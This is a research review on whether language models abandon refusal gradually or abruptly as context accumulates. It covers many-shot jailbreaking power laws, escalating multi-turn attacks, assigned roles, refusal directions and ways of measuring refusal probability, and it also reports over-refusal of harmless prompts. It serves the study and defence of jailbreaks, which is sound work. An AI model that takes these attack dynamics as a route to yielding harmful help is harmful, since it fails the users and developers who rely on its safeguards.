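# Gradual erosion versus abrupt flips in how language models abandon refusal

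## Refusal, accumulated context and the meaning of "gradual" and "abrupt"

Refusal is the behaviour in which a language model declines a request. Chat assistants learn it late in training. In one common recipe, developers mix ordinary questions and answers with a small number of harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, and train the model to imitate both. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, applied this recipe to three small open models, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two of the models then gave safe replies to more than 90% of harmful test requests, and the smallest to about 75%. The training instilled a tendency to refuse, but an imprecise one, since all three models also turned down more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

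Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes refusals of requests that lack necessary information or exceed the model's abilities. The concern here is with harmful requests that a model declines at the start of a conversation but grants later.

A language model writes each reply on the basis of all the text in front of it, so a request at turn ten arrives together with nine turns of history. This accumulated context can build up in three ways, all of which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, list in their survey of earlier attacks:

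- Many example dialogues. A single long prompt holds a series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, and the real request comes last. Each exchange is a "shot", and the effect grows with the number of shots along a regular curve, a power law.
- Escalating conversations. The user starts with something harmless and moves towards the harmful request over several turns.
- Assigned roles. The user gives the model a character or a profession and keeps it in that role from turn to turn.

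### A signal, a probability and a reply

Suppose a model refuses at turn one and complies at turn nine. Whether the change was gradual depends on which quantity we measure. One is an internal signal, some combination of the model's activations (the long lists of numbers inside it) that differs between requests it refuses and requests it accepts. This signal affects a second quantity, the refusal probability, which is the share of refusals we would expect if we sampled many replies to the same conversation at that turn. The user sees neither quantity, only a single sampled reply.

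A full refusal followed by a full answer looks like a jump in any transcript, whether the model's probability of refusing fell gradually or suddenly. If that probability falls by ten points a turn, from 90% at turn one to 10% at turn nine, the user may well see five refusals and then an answer. A model whose refusal probability dropped from 99% to 1% between turns five and six would very likely produce the same transcript. Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token (a word or a piece of one). This makes the jump look even sharper, because a slow drift changes nothing visible until a compliant opening becomes more likely than the refusing one.

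Lu and colleagues point out that a model's refusal probability can rise before any refusal appears. This hidden change can be sizeable. While they were training one of their models, its probability of refusing a plain request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle part of training, even though its general ability and answer quality held up. Similarly, refusal probability can fall before the model stops refusing. The same failure can therefore be described as both gradual and abrupt. Li and colleagues, who treat a conversation as movement through hidden states, report both a steady drift in the model's internal representations and abrupt transitions.

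The horizontal axis matters as much. Context can be counted in tokens, turns, shots or the logarithm of the number of shots, and a change that looks gradual on one of these can look abrupt on another. For example, a prompt with 200 example dialogues (shots) is one turn, so if refusal declines evenly over those shots, a plot by shots shows a slope but a plot by turns shows a single drop. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same width, so going from 100 to 200 shots takes up as much room as going from 1 to 2. A change that looks steady on that axis will look fast at first and then ever slower when plotted against the number of shots.

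"Gradual" sometimes describes change across a model's layers rather than across a conversation. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradual build-up of refusal over the successive layers of computation that produce one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a refusing first word climbs from about layer 11 to layer 25. This shows how a refusal forms within a single reply, but not how refusal fades over twenty turns.

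### Three ways to measure refusal probability

The direct method is to send the model the same text repeatedly and count each kind of reply. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) did this with 876 harmful requests and four open models, drawing 20 replies per request from each model and having another model label every reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. A single reply may therefore be enough for ranking models, but it is much less suitable for locating the point where a model switches from refusing to complying, because that search concerns the requests whose labels vary.

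Two features of Larsen's data limit what we can conclude from these figures. First, the instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, 89% of which were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none about self-harm. Second, the 20 draws mixed four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is), so the count does not estimate the refusal probability at any one temperature. A single draw agreed with the majority 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.

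Estimating the chance of compliance by counting responses is also imprecise. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from 20 draws has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If all 20 draws are refusals, the true chance could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). A slow climb from 1% to 10% would therefore be hard to detect.

Anyone who can read the model's output probabilities can avoid the counting. Lu and colleagues wrote down a list S of typical refusal phrases and added up the probability that the model assigns to each phrase y after the prompt x:

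P_refuse(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all y in S

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The sum of these probabilities over the list can detect tendencies to refuse that are far too weak to show up in 20 draws. However, it misses refusals that use words outside the list, and it counts some refusals twice because the list has both "I'm not able" and a longer phrase with the same opening. The sum is best read as an index that rises and falls with the tendency to refuse.

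The method that requires the least compute uses the probability of a single token. Models begin their refusals in very few ways, so the probability of a typical first token ("I", from "I cannot", in several model families) can serve as a proxy for the probability of refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this shortcut in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* to screen many prompts without generating replies.

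Epifantsev and colleagues tested the shortcut on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They removed the answer options to make the questions open-ended, then sampled ten replies per question from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B. They identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases and compared the first tokens of refusals and other replies. For Llama, "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other replies. For Qwen, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies.

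These figures are strong but have two weaknesses. Replies were marked as refusals if they contained phrases like "I cannot", which begin with "I", so some of the agreement follows from how refusals were identified. Refusals were also rare. Qwen produced 375 among more than 29,000 replies, and about 230 (0.8%) of the rest opened with the token, so only about 60% of the Qwen replies that opened with it were refusals. For Llama the share is about 87%.

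The first-token probability may also be unreliable in long conversations, which the check did not cover. Context may change how a model opens its replies as well as whether it refuses. A model playing an assigned role could refuse in character without starting with "I", or could start a compliant story with "I". The probability would then change without a matching change in refusal. Studies that use this measure over many turns need to check it again at late turns, preferably against sampled replies that a person has read.

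### The refusal direction

The usual measure of the internal signal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged each group's activations at a given layer and token position. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction, r. The refusal projection of a new prompt is the component of its activation vector x along that direction, x · r / |r|.

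Two interventions by Arditi and colleagues showed that this was more than a correlation. When they erased the component along r throughout a model, it largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added r, it refused harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

Some studies report the cosine between the activation and the direction, which ignores the length of the activation vector. In Epifantsev and colleagues' data for Llama, harmless prompts had a cosine of about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. The open WMDP questions that the model refused more often than not had cosines of only 0.11 or 0.12. A prompt can therefore be much closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones on this measure and still be refused most of the time, so refusal probability need not change at a constant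 rate along the direction.

There is also more than one such direction. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, with some pairs close to perpendicular. Yet pushing the model along any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a model's representation that a request is harmful is separable from its representation that it should refuse, and can persist when an attack has suppressed the refusal. One internal signal may therefore weaken while another remains intact, so any claim about a model's internal signal has to specify which one was measured.

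### Grading replies

Replies can also comply to different degrees. A judge score grades how far a reply complies, often from 1 to 5, and is usually given by a second language model but sometimes by a person. On the scale that Li and colleagues use, 1 is full refusal, 2 partial refusal, 3 weak compliance, 4 strong compliance and 5 full compliance, and only a 5 counts as a safety failure. The grades are ordered, but the steps between them need not be equal, so a score that rises by one point each turn is not evidence that anything else is changing evenly.

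Judges disagree, mostly over the middle grades. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 replies. They agreed on 89.1% and most often disagreed over whether a reply was a refusal or partial compliance. The share of requests that changed label also depends on how partial compliance is scored. Averaged over the four models, it was 24.9% under three-way scoring, 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

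The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains compliance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this rate depends on how studies count successes. Some studies draw one reply per request, while others draw many and count the request as a success if any reply complies. If each of K independent draws has a chance p of compliance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the same model and request, with p = 1%, the chance of recording a success is 1% with one draw and 98% with 392 draws, a number used in a published experiment.

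Judge errors shift the measured rate further. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each truly comply half the time, and a judge that labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The judge errs in different directions on the two systems, so their measured compliance rates average 60% and 46%.

### Log-odds and transition width

Percentages are awkward for tracking a change that begins near zero. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the risk but is invisible on most plots. Arditi and colleagues therefore converted their first-token probabilities to the log-odds of refusal, which spread out the values near 0 and 1. Reversing the sign gives the log-odds of compliance, which are more convenient for studying failures. They are the natural logarithm of the probability of compliance divided by the probability of refusal.

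| Log-odds of compliance | Odds, compliance to refusal | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 to 55 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Every reply in the table counts as either a refusal or compliance, so partial compliance has to be assigned to one or the other first. Each row adds 2 to the log-odds, but the chance of compliance rises by about 10 percentage points, then 38, then 38, then 10. Equal steps in log-odds therefore produce a probability curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. The row with log-odds of zero is the crossover point, the amount of context at which compliance becomes more likely than refusal.

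The transition width measures how steeply compliance rises. It is the amount of added context that takes the chance of compliance from 10% to 90%. In log-odds, this is a rise from −2.2 to +2.2, so if each unit of context adds a constant amount s to the log-odds, the width is 4.4 / s. The transition takes eleven turns if each turn adds 0.4, and less than three quarters of a turn if each adds 6.

From here on, a change is abrupt when its transition width is smaller than the step that one turn makes. In the eleven-turn case, someone who samples replies at every turn will observe intermediate probabilities. In the other case, the model can go from almost certain refusal to almost certain compliance from one turn to the next. The definition depends on the size of the turn. If each example dialogue adds 0.02, the width is 220 shots, which is gradual for someone who adds ten shots at a time and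 abrupt for someone who pastes in 400. If instead each doubling of the shots adds 1, the width is a ratio, and the transition ends at about 21 times as many shots as it began with.

The literature offers three competing views of how a model moves from its first refusal to eventual compliance. On the gradual view, each addition of context lowers the probability of refusal a little, and the model complies at some point during the decline. On the threshold view, refusal stays nearly certain until the context reaches a critical amount, then collapses within about a turn, so measured probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. On the repeated-attempts view, added context has no effect of its own, so the hazard (the chance that refusal fails at a given turn if it has held until then) stays roughly constant, and eventual compliance becomes more likely only because there are more attempts.

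## The case for gradual erosion

On the gradual view, each earlier turn, example or sentence shifts the log-odds of compliance by a small amount. Most raise them, some more than others, and a few lower them. A model that starts at −8 will show no sign of change for a long time, because moving from −8 to −5 only raises the chance of compliance from 0.03% to 0.7%. Further increases of the same size then bring it to even odds. On this view, the piece of context just before the first compliant reply is not special, and deleting it would only have delayed the failure.

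The way language models work gives some reason to expect gradual erosion. Next-word prediction trains a model to treat everything earlier in a document as evidence about what comes next, so an assistant's accommodating replies earlier in a transcript are evidence that it will keep accommodating. Refusal training makes such replies less likely, but enough evidence can outweigh it.

If refusal erodes gradually, resampling the reply many times midway through such a conversation should produce some refusals and some compliance, and no single piece of context should be indispensable.

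### A power law in the number of examples

The best-known evidence comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), which studied long prompts full of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude 2.0. On a range of tasks, prompts with 5 of these exchanges had no effect, while prompts with 256 worked consistently.

Those two results fit a slow change as well as a sudden one. To see what happened in between, Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer they had prepared in advance. They reported it as a negative log-probability, −log P, which is zero when the model is certain to give the answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many harmful requests, it followed a power law in the number of shots n:

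−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls, and K is the floor it approaches as the number of shots grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, and each doubling of the number of shots multiplies the negative log-probability by 2^(−α).

To see how such a law affects probabilities, let C be 8, α be 1/2 and K be 0, so that −log P equals 8/√n. These numbers do not describe any real model.

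| Shots | −log P | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

No single example here raises the probability of compliance by more than about one percentage point, yet 256 of them take the model from almost certain refusal to probable compliance. If every reply that doesn't comply counts as a refusal, compliance becomes as likely as refusal at about 133 examples. Its probability rises from 10% at 12 examples to 90% at nearly 5,800.

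The measured curves were regular over a wide range. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy. All five reached the straight part of the curve with enough shots, and about 128 were sufficient for them to adopt the harmful behaviour. On requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful replies was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

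The negative log-probability of correct answers to harmless trivia and reasoning questions also fell as a power law in the number of examples. Anil and colleagues see this as some evidence that many-shot prompts work through in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up patterns from examples in its prompt. This supports the gradual view because it would explain the loss of refusal through something models do all the time, without requiring a separate safety mechanism to break.

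For a long written answer, −log P on the vertical axis measures how likely the model is to produce one particular wording. In the plots for requests involving deception, the average is above 500, so the chance of that exact text is practically zero at any number of shots. Each added example shows the usual length, tone and layout of the answers, which may make the wording more predictable without increasing the model's inclination to comply at the same rate. The yes/no questions largely avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single word.

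### A replication, and a disagreement about training

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, repeated the measurement on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with 0 to 48 shots. They used three sets of harmful requests and one set in which the examples showed an assistant insulting the user. The negative log-probability per token, averaged over 100 requests for each set, again fell along a power law.

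They also let the model answer and had two other models judge whether each reply was appropriate. One of the judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave these results:

| Test set | Appropriate replies at 0 shots | At 4 shots | At 48 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | 95% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmful requests 2 | 99% | 94% | 71% |
| Harmful requests 3 | 99% | 97% | 79% (at 28 shots, the most tested for this set) |
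| Insults | 98% | 58% | 4% |

More examples had a larger effect in every set, but the effect grew at very different rates. Four examples made the model insult the user in about 40% of cases but barely affected its answers to harmful requests.

The two teams disagree about what training does to the curve. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but did not change the exponent, and that training aimed at many-shot prompts did the same. The model started out safer, but its resistance fell at the same rate with each doubling of the examples. In the invented case above, doubling C from 8 to 16 moves the crossover point from 133 shots to 533, which delays the failure but does not prevent it.

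Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that end in a proper reply, and found that the slope changed. The clearest comparison uses prompts with improvised speaker labels in their invented exchanges, because a provider can strip a model's own labels from what users submit. The slopes for the four sets, in the order of the table, went from −0.022 to −0.013, from −0.003 to +0.003, from −0.007 to +0.001, and from −0.013 to +0.005. The intercepts moved by 0.05 at most. After training, extra examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely in three of the four sets. In the other set, its likelihood still rose with extra examples, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the trained model would begin to fail on that set at about 256 shots, roughly four times what fits in its context window.

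They think their training flattened the slope because it included prompts with improvised labels, and they warn that using a small model may make the results look too favourable. The trained Llama model still learned a harmless pattern task from examples as well as it had before, although Anil and colleagues had worried that protecting a model against many-shot prompts might damage in-context learning in general. The steady weakening of refusal as examples accumulate therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained, and a developer may be able to remove much of it without stopping the model from learning from its context.

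### What an average can hide

Both power laws describe averages over many requests, and a smooth average does not show that any one conversation eroded. An average −log P of 2 could come from 100 requests that each have a 14% chance of a harmful answer, or from 50 requests with a 98% chance and 50 with a 2% chance. Every request in the first group is partway to compliance, but hardly any in the second group is. Staggered thresholds, where each request switches at its own number of shots, can also produce a smooth average.

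The table of judged replies does not show whether refusal erodes gradually or flips abruptly on a given request. Ackerman and Panickssery used greedy decoding, so each request produced one reply at each number of shots, and the percentages count how many of the 100 requests the model no longer refused. Their design would allow a better test, because the longer prompts for each request keep all the examples from the shorter ones and add more. The probability for each request could therefore be followed from 0 to 48 shots, but the published curves are averages over the 100 requests.

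A smooth curve for a single request would be stronger evidence of gradual erosion. Even then, the reply could change suddenly, because the probability of refusal follows an S-shaped curve as evidence accumulates. A defender of the gradual view would at least want to see intermediate probabilities within one conversation.

### One conversation, sentence by sentence

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) made such a measurement on Llama 2 70B in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, which presents an automated form of the escalating conversation. They used a mild three-turn example that ends with the model writing a paragraph around a swear word. They tracked how likely the model's reply was to begin with "Sure" and how likely it was to begin with "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals.

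They first left out whole turns. The final request had a 99.9% chance of success after both earlier turns, but 17.3% when the first turn was missing. The second request succeeded 99.99% of the time after the first turn and 36.2% of the time on its own. The wording of each request stayed the same, so these differences suggest that earlier turns do more than add further attempts, at least in this conversation.

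The sizes of the changes fit the gradual view less well. The first turn alone accounts for the rise from 17.3% to 99.9%, which adds about 8.5 to the log-odds. At that rate, the transition width is about half a turn, so the change is abrupt under the definition in the previous section.

Russinovich and colleagues found evidence for gradual erosion within a single turn. They took the model's last reply before the final request, cut it down to its first sentence, and then restored the other sentences one at a time. The chance of compliance rose with each added sentence, except when a restored sentence included a reminder that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence had the most influence, but when they deleted it and repeated the procedure, the chance of compliance still climbed to 100%. They continued removing the most influential sentences and got similar results.

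This is good evidence against a single trigger sentence but weaker evidence against a threshold. A model that switches once it has read enough related text, whatever the exact sentences, would also switch without the fourth sentence, perhaps a little later. Distinguishing a threshold from gradual erosion would require counting how many sentences left the model at intermediate probabilities, across many conversations. Russinovich and colleagues worked through one example on one model and relied on the first word of the reply, a proxy that context can distort.

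Another of their results suggests that the erosion was narrow. When they reworded the final request but kept the earlier turns, its chance of success dropped below 1%. If the earlier turns had lowered the model's resistance to the whole task, the reworded request should also have been more likely to succeed. In this example, the earlier turns seem to have made one particular next step likely, while the model's refusal of a slightly different request for the same thing remained almost intact.

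### Shifting beliefs

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked more broadly at accumulated context, comparing models' stated beliefs before and after it built up. In one experiment, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety requests that one had accepted and the other had refused. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5 moved by an average of 29 points on a 0–100 scale of agreement. When the other model only tried to persuade it by supplying relevant facts, GPT-5 changed position in 72.7% of cases.

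Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds and found that the models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off. The models' actions, which the researchers inferred from choices in simulated tasks, kept shifting as the rounds went on. The actions fit the gradual view well. The stated positions look more like a quick early change, but the shortest conversation tested was two rounds, so the results don't show how that change began.

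Geng and colleagues also had models read political books in portions of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer portions of conservative books generally produced larger shifts in the models' answers, while progressive books usually produced a shift early or not at all. To test whether a few passages were responsible, they blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 changed its answers in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts and in 83% to 90% of cases after reading the blanked versions. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figure fell from 17% with the full texts to 7% with 200 sentences missing. For Grok 4, at least, the influence was spread widely over the text, much as it was over the sentences in Russinovich and colleagues' example.

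It is uncertain how far this applies to refusal. The published totals combine safety requests with moral dilemmas, and training reinforces a model's opinion about gun control much less than its refusal to help with a weapon. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 may reflect this difference. According to Geng and colleagues, it was harder to persuade partly because it often refused the safety requests, which also made it more likely to convince the other model that a request was harmful.

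### One harmless turn and the refusal signal

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, measured a signal much closer to refusal. Their method adjusts a model's activations during generation only when an internal gate opens. They computed a refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with those it complied with. The gate averages the cosine between this direction and the activations at the prompt's last token over all layers, and opens if the average is above zero.

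On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gate opened for 93.0% of 200 harmful requests. When Kwon and colleagues placed one harmless question on the same topic, along with the model's answer, before each request, the gate opened for 89.5%. The rate fell from 94% to 88% in one set of 100 requests and from 92% to 91% in the other.

The gradual view predicts a small drop after one harmless turn, and the drop here was about 0.44 in log-odds. If each further turn lowered the log-odds by the same amount, the gate would open for only half of the requests after about six turns. No evidence supports that extrapolation yet, because Kwon and colleagues added only one turn. They call the setting minimal and interpret the result as a sign that the signal is largely stable. The drop is also a net change of seven requests out of 200, and each percentage has a standard error of about two points.

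The percentage of open gates may understate how much the cosines moved. The gate depends only on whether the average cosine is above or below zero, so the cosine could have fallen for nearly all 200 requests while only a few crossed zero. Recording the cosines at every turn of a longer conversation would be far more informative than counting open gates.

### Context length on its own

So far, the added context has related to the request or to the assistant's behavior. In a simpler version of the gradual view, refusal weakens as text of any kind accumulates.

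Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model with access to simulated tools receives harmful tasks of several steps. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, and in the main comparison the padding consisted of random tokens placed after the task. The four models behaved quite differently:

- GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, going from about 5% to about 40%. With 800,000 tokens its refusal rate came down again.
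- Grok 4 Fast refused less often. It started at about 80% and declined gradually once the padding passed 5,000 tokens. The paper's abstract puts the rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, while its results section describes it as half the starting rate.
- GPT-5 had a very high refusal rate that did not fall with padding.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with up to 50,000 tokens, then much more as the padding approached the limit of its context window.

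Only Grok 4 Fast looks like a case of erosion, and a general breakdown may explain it. Between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, its performance dropped steeply on both harmful and harmless tasks, and at 200,000 tokens it scored zero on the harmless ones. The model may have failed to refuse because it could no longer follow the task. It refused less but did not comply more, since it was failing to complete the harmful tasks too. The increases in refusal are just as hard to interpret, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them.

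Guard models, the separate classifiers that developers use to label text as safe or unsafe, show a related decline. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe texts they caught fell steadily as the texts grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, by 50 percentage points on average. When harmless filler surrounded the unsafe passage, the share fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the unsafe passage replaced the filler, it fell only from about 85% to about 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking proportion of unsafe text, and a smaller part from length itself.

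A guard model classifies text rather than holding a conversation, so these figures cannot substitute for a chat model's refusal probability. They do suggest why token count predicts so little. A long history of harmless turns could cause a classifier to miss a harmful request, while random padding of the same length made one chat model refuse more. The gradual view is easier to defend when its proponents measure context by its relevance to the request, but they must then accept that some text does not change the log-odds of compliance or even lowers them.

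## The case for a threshold

On the threshold view, a model is always either refusing or complying, and context matters only because it can push the model past the threshold between the two. Once the model has switched to complying, its own compliant replies help keep it complying. The last piece of context before the switch would have changed nothing five turns earlier, even though it looks decisive.

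The threshold view predicts some results that are hard to explain as gradual erosion. In Russinovich and colleagues' example, a single earlier turn took the model from probable refusal to almost certain compliance. A sudden change of reply is weak support for a threshold, though, because any steep S-shaped curve can be described as two states with a boundary. If the two states are real, the model should also tend to stay in the state it is in, its internal signal should cross the boundary in roughly one step, and bringing it back should take more than it would have taken to stop it from crossing.

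### Whether a refusal carries over

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models stay in their current state. They ran conversations of 20 alternating turns on three open models, using questions from two benchmarks of unsafe requests, and labelled each reply by searching for typical refusal phrases. They then treated the conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one.

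After a refusal, the models refused the next request about 90% of the time on both benchmarks. After a compliant reply, they complied again 67% of the time on one benchmark and 70% on the other. If the previous reply made no difference, the two probabilities for each benchmark would sum to 1, but they sum to 1.57 and 1.59. Factual errors carried over much less, with sums of about 1.12.

Much of this persistence may arise because Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions so that each resembled the one before. A model that refuses one question about forged documents will probably refuse the next, even if its previous reply has no effect. The persistence shrank when they shuffled the questions. In a better check, they compared Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the same question after a refusal and after a compliant reply. A previous refusal raised the chance of refusing by 17 percentage points on one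 benchmark and by 5 on the other. In the main experiment, the differences were 57 and 59 points, averaged over the three models.

The last reply had by far the most influence on whether the model refused next, but replies two and three turns back also had some, which a two-state chain does not allow. A model that had refused three times in a row was therefore more likely to refuse again than one that had refused only once. This looks more like accumulation than a switch between two states.

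Simhi and colleagues' internal measurements give more support to the threshold view. The angle between the average activations for refusals and for other replies was 34 to 67 degrees, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 6 to 14 degrees for wrong and right factual answers. When a model switched between refusing and complying, its activations rotated 74% to 94% of the way in a single turn. However, these activations come from the first token of the answer, when the model is already writing "I" or something else, so the two groups would separate clearly even if its inclination to refuse had changed slowly. Activations from just before the reply would be a fairer test.

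### One large step and two small ones

Li and colleagues followed the refusal projection of Llama-3-8B through conversations that combine an assigned role with escalation. At the final layer, it changed as follows:

| Point in the conversation | Refusal projection | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, no context | 2.35 | |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 | 94% |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 | 2% |
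| After turn 3 | −0.008 | 4% |

Almost all of the decay that Li and colleagues call monotonic had happened by the end of the first turn. A monotonic decline can be abrupt, and these figures give little support to the idea of a steady drift.

They also plotted the model's final-layer activations on a plane and found a two-phase path. The first step goes from a region of refusals to a region of compliant replies, and the later steps are short and stay within that region. They conclude that safety can fail without gradual erosion.

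This is the best internal evidence for a threshold, but it has several weaknesses. The most serious is that the first step changed the wording of the request as well as adding context. The refusal direction separates instructions that sound harmful from those that sound harmless, so a milder wording would lower the projection even if the conversation had no effect on the model's readiness to refuse. Li and colleagues observe that harmless technical and creative conversations also have low refusal activation. The table does not include the projection for the original request, word for word, after each turn.

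Kwon and colleagues' experiment from the previous section comes close to that comparison. Adding one harmless turn before an unchanged request barely lowered the share of requests that opened the refusal gate. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, is closely related to the one Li and colleagues used. The two results do not conflict, because the added turns were of different kinds, but they suggest that a first turn does not push a model over a boundary just by being present.

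Li and colleagues' own removal tests support the same conclusion. With everything in place, 94% of 100 harmful requests led to a failure on this model. Removing the accumulated history and sending each query on its own lowered the failure rate by 25.5 points. Removing the role lowered it by 17.8 points, and restoring the original wording lowered it by 11.6. Accumulated history was the largest single contributor, but a little over two thirds of the requests would still have led to a failure without it. In those cases, the wording, the role or the number of attempts must have been enough to carry the model across a boundary without context built up over turns.

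It is also unclear where the boundary would lie. Li and colleagues compared their conversations with those of two earlier methods and found that even the strongest of these left the refusal projection substantially positive. Yet on the same model, with a different set of requests, the earlier methods produced failures in 85.5% and 79.0% of cases, not far below the 89.0% for Li and colleagues' own method. A model can evidently comply while the projection still indicates refusal. If compliance has a threshold, it is not a projection of zero, and it may not be a value of this projection at all.

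The plot of the two-phase path is weak evidence for a different reason. Li and colleagues drew it with t-SNE, which places points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. It does not preserve the distances between groups that are far apart, and it often draws a thinly populated region as a gap. A long first step on such a plot shows that the activations moved to a different neighbourhood, but not how far they moved. The projections are much better evidence because they are distances along a single direction.

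Another claim of abruptness comes from Li and colleagues, who report that mutual information peaks sharply at single words, the names that introduce the model's role. Mutual information here measures how much the activations at a word reveal about whether the model will comply. They illustrate this with one request, and their appendix describes the plotted quantity as a cosine similarity in one place and as mutual information in another. Even if the peaks are real, they only show which words carry information about the outcome, not that those words make the model switch from refusing to complying.

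All of this internal analysis comes from one model with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested four others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found failure rates of 74% to 96% within seven turns. The failures are therefore not limited to a small model, but a final failure rate doesn't show whether refusal eroded gradually or flipped abruptly. Early successful attacks don't show this either, such as those in *ADVERSA* (2026), where all four successes came within the first two rounds.

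*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attack text the same and varied only unrelated context, so differences in the attack's wording can't explain its results. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) was applied to the model's state just before it replied. Given one successful attack and one failed attack, the probe ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. Across contexts, the attack success rate rose with the average position along the probe's axis, with a correlation of 0.94. Context can therefore shift both the internal signal and the outcome with no change to the request.

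The nearly linear correlation suggests gradual erosion more than an abrupt flip. Contexts in the middle of the axis had intermediate success rates, whereas a single sharp threshold would put most contexts near 0% or 100%. But as with the averaged power laws, the same trend could appear if individual requests each had a sharp threshold at a different point.

### Shuffling, cutting and adding refusals

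If history pushes a model across a boundary, then changing the history should move it back, even when the final request stays the same. Li and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- Order. They shuffled the earlier turns without changing their content, three times with different random orders, and averaged the scores. Compliance fell substantially.
- Amount. They cut each earlier turn to its first 30% or 50%, or kept only the last one or two turns. Compliance fell here too, and keeping two turns worked less well than keeping one.
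- Refusals. They inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history, or put one in place of the first turn. Every version lowered compliance, most of all when the refusal came late or replaced the first turn.

These tests show that the reply depends on the earlier conversation as well as the final request. They rule out the simplest version of the repeated-attempts view, in which the earlier conversation has no effect. They are less useful for choosing between a threshold and gradual erosion.

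Li and colleagues infer from the shuffled histories that a conversation's path matters, not only its content. That would count against a gradual view in which every turn adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of compliance, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. But the gradual view doesn't need fixed amounts. If recent text weighs more than older text, or if a turn only makes sense after the one before it, order will matter without any boundary. A shuffled story is also harder to follow.

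The last two turns together did worse than the last turn alone, which could not happen if every added turn raised the log-odds. Li and colleagues suggest that the second-to-last turn acts as noise once the opening is missing. A defender of the threshold view could say that the opening establishes the complying state and later turns only maintain it. A defender of the gradual view could reply that some turns lower the log-odds, as some restored sentences did in Russinovich and colleagues' example.

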